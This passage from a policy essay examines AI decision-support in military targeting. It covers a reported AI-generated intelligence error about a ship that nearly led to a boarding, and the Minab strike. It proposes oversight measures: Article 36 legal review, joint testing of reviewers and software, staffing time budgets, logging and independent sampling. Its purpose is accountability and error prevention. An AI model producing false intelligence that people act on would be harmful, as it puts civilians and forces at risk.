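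American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's story at length, adds that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

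People caught the mistake, but it is unclear why they looked again. The same safeguard should be there next time if a rule requires a second check before forces board a foreign ship, but it may not be if one officer happened to be suspicious. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. These accounts do not connect the incident with Maven.

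Using AI again to write the report may have done as much damage as the original mistake. Readers are likely to question the sources of a rough chatbot note, whereas a report in the standard format looks as though a trained person has assessed the evidence. In Gaza, according to the Post, reports to senior commanders likewise did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm. The officials who dealt with the ship discovered AI's role once they looked, but by then an operation was under way.

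A human analyst might also have misread the cargo information. One incident does not show that chatbots make such errors more often than people, and there are no published figures for either. But people familiar with the systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information. One source said there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

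### The records and what is public

To judge human involvement in these cases, an outsider would need records from before and during each decision, but very few of those records are public.

| Record | What it could show | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images of Minab | When the school became separate from the base | Yes |
| UN fact-finding report | A legal assessment of the Minab strike | Yes |
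| Pentagon investigation report on Minab | The military's own findings and the evidence for them | No, but officials have described parts of it |
| Full history of the Minab entry in the target database | When somebody last checked the site, and against what | No |
| Log of alerts about old intelligence | Who overrode them, and for how many targets | No |
| Maven's log and software version | Whether software ranked or recommended the school, and what each reviewer saw | No |
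| Review times and rejections for the first day's targets | How much checking people did, and how often they refused | No |
| Legal advice, casualty estimate and final approval for Minab | What the lawyer and the commander knew | No |
| The analyst's questions to the chatbot, its answers and the ship report | Whether the mistake began with the data, the chatbot or the analyst | No |

The investigation report would be the easiest to release, because officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but it is uncertain how much the Pentagon will publish. Cooper also ordered the investigation into a strike by his own command, as Crist had after the Vincennes shooting. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays another CNN report that the military delayed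 an intelligence review tied to the strike.

The log of alerts would be especially useful because it should cover many targets besides Minab. Suppose the first day's list had 1,000 targets, and the intelligence on 400 of them was old. If officers overrode all 400 alerts, they had in effect switched the safeguard off, and Minab was the case where the consequences became public. If they verified 397 and overrode three, the failure was much narrower, and an investigator would want to know what was different about those three.

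The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of these records secret, since a full target file could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence. Counts of the alerts that officers overrode or the nominations that reviewers rejected would reveal far less.

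## How an assessment could be carried out

An assessor inside an armed force could get most of the records about Minab that outsiders lack, if someone had decided before the war to keep them. She could also do much of her work before the first strike.

Armed forces already carry out parts of such an assessment for weapons. Many of the published proposals for decision support come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its 2025 report *AI for Military Decision-Making* builds on the paper by Probasco and colleagues. In the table, "synthesis" marks steps that follow from the experiments, trials and inquiries described earlier but have no official standing.

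| Stage | Evidence | Assessor | Stop or restrict use if | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the decision | Written statement of the system's task, its users and the judgements left to people | Headquarters staff and a lawyer, with a check from outside the unit | Nobody can name who makes each judgement, and from what information | Proposal on scope; synthesis on reserved judgements |
| Review legality | Design, training data, test results and planned procedures | Lawyers with technical advisers | No lawful use exists, or the force cannot meet the conditions for one | Practice for weapons in some states; disputed for decision support |
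| Test and certify | Errors that trained users catch with the current software | Testers independent of the developer and the unit | Users and software together miss more errors than a limit set beforehand | Proposal; synthesis on the joint pass mark |
| Set limits | Staffing, workload and expected conditions | Commander, with an outside check of the arithmetic | Nominations exceed what the reviewers can check | Proposal, modelled on existing rules of engagement; synthesis on the time budget |
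| Record decisions | Automatic logs, reasons and incident reports | Responsible AI officer | The log cannot show what a reviewer saw | Proposal; synthesis on the log's contents |
| Sample afterwards | Random approvals, rejections and cases the software passed over | Inspectors outside the chain of command | Reviewers missed visible errors more often than the limit allows | Synthesis |
| Repeat | List of changes to software, staff, area and rules | The same assessors as before | A change takes the system outside its tested conditions | Practice for major changes to weapons in some states; proposal for decision support |

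The stages overlap in practice. According to Woodcock, Klonowska said on the 2023 panel that developers go back and forth between design and use, watching how people interact with a system and then redesigning it. Klonowska wanted lawyers involved from the beginning, because early choices, such as how to define a target, affect later legal decisions.

### Defining the decision

The assessor should start from a particular decision, such as whether to put a building on the strike list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that armed forces should judge whether a particular system is acceptable for a particular use, not whether AI is acceptable in general. A force might reasonably approve image-recognition software for finding damaged bridges but reject it for nominating houses as targets.

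For each use, the headquarters writes a statement of what the software will do and which judgements people will make. In the warehouse case, it would reserve the proportionality judgement for the commander. The statement should also list the information each person needs, since the commander cannot weigh a danger that her summary leaves out. The War on the Rocks article urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements to reserve for people, before they fully integrate these systems.

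CSET suggests asking whether users understand the system's scope and whether its training data support its conclusions. Some tools have a scope narrow enough for testers to cover, such as one that works out what a sniper could see from a given point. Probasco and colleagues worry more about products built on large language models and promoted as a kind of all-purpose "battle buddy", which can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and send commands to a vehicle. Users are likely to try such a product on untested tasks, so the statement should list forbidden as well as permitted uses.

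Asking about the data can reveal weaknesses before any test. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from images of Houston may do badly in Germany. One sensor that sends far more reports than the others can distort the picture. Better data cannot remove all uncertainty, because the rocket crew may not yet have decided whether to return tonight. Probasco and colleagues therefore prefer a display showing how often unrest has followed certain indicators to one giving a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. A reviewer who sees the past cases can ask how many there were and how closely they resemble the present one.

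### Legal review and the dispute over Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define these terms. The article clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far it covers decision-support systems. They say that states have not yet addressed this question systematically.

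Klonowska (2022) argues that legal reviews of new weapons should also cover decision-support systems. She notes that states and scholars tend to call the procedure a "weapons review", although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also mentions means and methods of warfare. She says the drafters left these terms open partly so that states could not avoid a review by developing or defining new tools differently. She relies on a 2003 definition by Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces. He described means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. She adds that many states now review cyber tools, which may cause damage only through a chain of effects.

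Klonowska proposes four questions for deciding whether an item needs a review:

- Could the item or its use violate international law?
- Is it an integral part of critical military decisions, such as targeting?
- Does it interpret or filter information into something people can act on?
- Does the force intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

Target-recognition software meets the third criterion, but a plain video feed does not. Her longer book chapter, *Article 36* (2022), words some of the criteria differently and requires an item to meet all four. The software that flagged the warehouse would qualify under either version. The first question, whether a system could violate the law, is slightly awkward because the review is meant to answer it. It works better as a quick screen, under which almost any targeting aid would need a review.

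Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, uses McClelland's definition and reaches a similar conclusion. He counts Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? as means of warfare because they help to identify targets, even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The ICRC would extend reviews to decision systems that enable cyber operations or form part of detention operations.

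According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate targeting program might escape review. The United States is not a party to the Protocol and treats its reviews as a matter of policy. Opponents of Klonowska's reading could also point to McClelland's word "direct", since a nomination has no effect until a person acts on it. Her reading still fits the purpose of the article better. If a state reviews a new missile but not the program that proposes its targets, the review misses much of what determines whether the attacks will be lawful.

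Any state can review decision support as a matter of policy without waiting for lawyers to settle this question. Buchan also argues that the general duty to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, in the Geneva Conventions and customary law, requires a review before a state fields a new means of warfare. That duty would also bind states outside the Protocol, although it applies at a later stage than Article 36 and covers only humanitarian law.

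Article 36 does not say who must carry out the review, so a committee, an official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field will have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. He expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, the reviewers may restrict the system to stable surroundings, require direct human control or reject it. He warns that good test results without a technical explanation "may be more luck than judgement". This warning undervalues large tests with representative cases, but unexplained accuracy in one place is a poor reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

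Secrecy is a serious obstacle at this stage. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, and says they tend to do so in secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a thorough review from a formality. But a state can disclose its procedure without revealing what a particular system does. Australia has published a guide to its reviews, and France has proposed that states exchange information about theirs. A government could also allow security-cleared inspectors from outside the defence ministry to read the full files, and publish how many systems its reviewers restricted or refused.

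Even a good review cannot ensure that commanders keep to its conditions. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes Gaza as a broader failure to follow humanitarian law rather than a straightforward breach of Article 36, and the soldiers' accounts support this reading. Even if reviewers had approved Lavender on condition that an analyst examined the intelligence on every person, commanders could still have dropped that check two weeks into the war. Reviewers should therefore write conditions that an inspector can later compare with the log, such as "an analyst opens the original intelligence for every name".

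### Testing and certifying people and software together

CSET treats the people and the machine as a single system whose capabilities and limits depend on the setting. It recommends thorough training for operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. Probasco and colleagues describe a training programme at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader in qualifying users.

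An examination mainly tests what people know about a system, and an analyst who can define automation bias might still approve a bad nomination at the end of a shift. In the joint test of reviewers and software, the unit's reviewers should use the current software, at the pace expected in operations, on files containing deliberately planted errors. The testers should set separate limits beforehand for wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The certificate should name the unit, the software version, the type of decision and the test conditions, because the result may not hold if any of these changes.

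People will try to game any indicator that affects them. If reviewers learn that most seeded errors involve old photographs, they may check the dates and little else. A headquarters that wants to look careful can tell its staff to reject a few unimportant nominations every day. Testers can make this harder by keeping the seeded errors secret, changing them often and comparing several measures. If a unit's rejections rise but its reviewers find no more of the seeded errors, the extra rejections are probably for show. Commanders should also keep test scores out of promotion decisions, so that reviewers have less reason to hide their doubts.

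A more fundamental objection is that certification can make a weak system look trustworthy. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken as states accept reduced human judgement and let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment. Certification could speed this up. A headquarters might answer every complaint about a strike by citing its certified system, and might come to regard the permitted one missed error in twenty as an acceptable loss.

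No procedure can remove this danger. It is smaller if certificates expire, if testers can and do refuse them, and if nobody may cite a certificate as evidence that a particular strike was lawful. A testing body that passes every system for years deserves suspicion. But abandoning the tests would leave weak systems in use and remove the best way to show that they are weak.

### Limits on use and a time budget

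CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system. Probasco and colleagues compare this with rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or relax as circumstances change. They add that a commander should be able to reverse a deployment. For example, she might allow the software to nominate vehicles in open country but not buildings in towns, and suspend its use when cloud prevents analysts from getting new images.

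She also needs a limit based on staffing, which her headquarters can calculate in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes 1,000 nominations a day and the headquarters promises that two reviewers will each spend 30 minutes on every one. The work required is

1,000 × 2 × 30 = 60,000 person-minutes = 1,000 hours = 125 eight-hour shifts a day

If the headquarters has only 24 such shifts, the time available is

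24 × 8 × 60 = 11,520 person-minutes, or about 11.5 person-minutes per nomination

Each of the two reviewers therefore has less than six minutes per nomination instead of the promised half-hour. If reviewers take the full half-hour, they can review 192 nominations a day, and the other 808 must wait.

Even these figures overstate the time available for review, because reviewers also take breaks, attend briefings and hand over to colleagues. If they spend six hours of each shift on files, the time falls to about 8.6 person-minutes per nomination. It can fall further when nominations arrive unevenly. If the 24 shifts are spread evenly over the day, eight people are on duty at once. If half of the nominations then arrive within three hours and need an answer in that time, those eight people have just under three person-minutes for each.

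An inspector can do this calculation without reading any target files. She needs only the number of nominations, the number of shifts and the promised review time, so secrecy is a weak reason for refusing her. If she finds that the unit decides on all 1,000 nominations a day with 24 shifts, it cannot be giving each one the promised review time. She cannot use the calculation to confirm that a unit is keeping its promise, because a headquarters with 125 shifts may still have reviewers who approve everything after a glance.

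The commander could add staff, but 125 shifts a day would take 175 people if each worked five days in seven. She could also cap the nominations at 192, or give simple cases less time. Suppose 800 of the nominations are vehicles in empty desert and need three minutes from each reviewer. They take 4,800 person-minutes, and the remaining 6,720 are enough to give 112 of the 200 harder cases the full half-hour from both reviewers, so only 88 have to wait. This works much better, provided the sorting is right. If the software sorts the cases and mistakes a farm vehicle near a house for a military lorry in the desert, each reviewer has only three minutes to catch the mistake. The testers should therefore seed errors among the supposedly simple cases too.

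Commanders will object that a cap slows them down. The War on the Rocks article takes seriously the argument that armed forces which fall behind their adversaries may suffer a strategic defeat. A rocket crew may drive away while its file is waiting, which can justify a shorter review, but that reason doesn't apply to a warehouse. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that faster decisions allow more attacks to take place before better information about the target arrives. A headquarters could record how many nominations lapsed while they waited and what happened afterwards, which would help show whether the cap does much harm.

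The same article proposes software that challenges nominations, which might help reviewers work faster. It concedes, however, that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, so the time budget has to include that work. Probasco and colleagues warn of pressure on commanders to "do more with less" once their superiors assume that software has reduced the need for staff. A commander can use the figures in the time budget to resist that pressure.

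### Recording decisions and incidents

According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, recommendations at the 2026 summit in A Coruña included documenting decisions made with automated weapons so that militaries can establish accountability. Decision support needs such records at least as much, because its influence may begin several steps before the attack. For each nomination, the log should record the software version, the data and score on the screen, any warnings and who overrode them, the files the reviewer opened, any doubts she noted, and the name and reasons of the person who decided. It should also keep a sample of the cases the software passed over.

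The War on the Rocks article describes how good records let investigators reconstruct what analysts had seen and assumed before the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021. If nobody can trace how software reached a nomination, investigators lose that part of the explanation, and the force loses a chance to learn from it.

Keeping records also takes time. If both reviewers spend two minutes writing down their reasons for each of the 1,000 nominations, they use 4,000 person-minutes, more than a third of the time the 24 shifts provide. The software should therefore record most items automatically, and people should enter only what it cannot record, such as their doubts and reasons.

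CSET proposes that units appoint Responsible AI officers to spread knowledge about AI, pass on new information, document system flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. The role is modeled on the safety officer, who already reports accidents in many units. Giving one person this duty makes it less likely that everyone will leave it to somebody else. But an officer whose next appointment depends on the unit's commander may hesitate to record the commander's mistakes, so someone outside the unit should write the officer's evaluation. The officer should also report near misses, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, which led to no boarding but exposed a weakness that could have mattered next time.

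Probasco and colleagues recommend publishing at least some incident reports. Other armed forces could learn from them, and regular openness might help a government convince a rival that a malfunction was not an attack. The campaign group Article 36 wants rules that require states to be transparent about the targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. A force may have good reasons to hide its sources and the details of a target, but it could still publish the number of incidents, the kind of failure and what it changed afterwards.

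If the log of recent decisions does not record what the reviewers saw, the commander should suspend the system, because nobody will be able to investigate a mistake properly.

### Sampling past decisions

Many errors go unreported because nobody notices them. Inspectors from outside the chain of command should therefore draw a random sample of past approvals, rejections and unflagged cases. Choosing the sample after the decisions prevents the original reviewers from giving those cases special care. Other analysts then receive each file as it stood at the time, without the original decision or the result of any strike, and have ample time to study it.

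The inspectors then compare both decisions with any evidence that has arrived since. They should separate mistakes that a reviewer could have found in the file from those that only later information revealed. This follows the legal standard of the reasonable commander. The inspectors should also investigate known incidents but count them separately, because adding them to a random sample would exaggerate the error rate.

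The reported check of Lavender's list shows why one early sample is not enough. After the army reportedly lowered the threshold, a new sample might have shown whether accuracy had fallen.

Counts cannot measure the quality of some decisions. In the War on the Rocks example, the enemy commander is involved in ceasefire talks but is also about to move to an unknown place, so an officer who waits may lose him. No error rate can show whether an officer who let him go judged well. Klonowska's warning against reducing human control to a fixed set of conditions also applies here.

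A bad score should be reason enough to stop using a system, but inspectors should never treat a good score alone as proof of good judgement. For difficult cases, they should interview those involved and write a reasoned opinion that includes any disagreement among themselves. Thresholds are still useful for countable mistakes. For example, if reviewers missed visible errors more often than their certificate allows, the unit should lose permission to use the system for that type of decision until it passes a new test.

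### Repeating the assessment after changes

Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat a legal review. Buchan would require a new review after a material change or when a state's legal obligations change, but he rejects continuous review. For example, he would require one if a program that defends a network were changed to attack an enemy's network, but not if a drone were made lighter to save fuel. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while they are in service.

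Buchan's rule is more practical for a full legal review, because lawyers could hardly repeat one for every software release. But changes that leave the program untouched, such as a lower threshold for marking suspects, a shorter review or automatic approval after sixty seconds, can alter its results as much as new code can.

The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect. A model trained on those data may then need re-evaluation or retraining. Probasco and colleagues recommend assessing units frequently, if not continuously.

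A workable compromise is to repeat a short joint test after each software release and whenever the unit moves to a different kind of area, replaces many of its reviewers or sees the enemy change its methods. Lawyers would repeat their review when the system's task, the human checks or the law changes. The unit should not decide alone whether a change is large enough to require a new test, because it has an incentive to avoid tests that slow its work. Its Responsible AI officer should report every change to the testers, and permission to use the system should lapse on a fixed date unless the testers renew it. In a war, commanders will ask for exemptions. If a named senior officer has to sign each exemption and give it an end date, investigators will at least know who accepted the risk.
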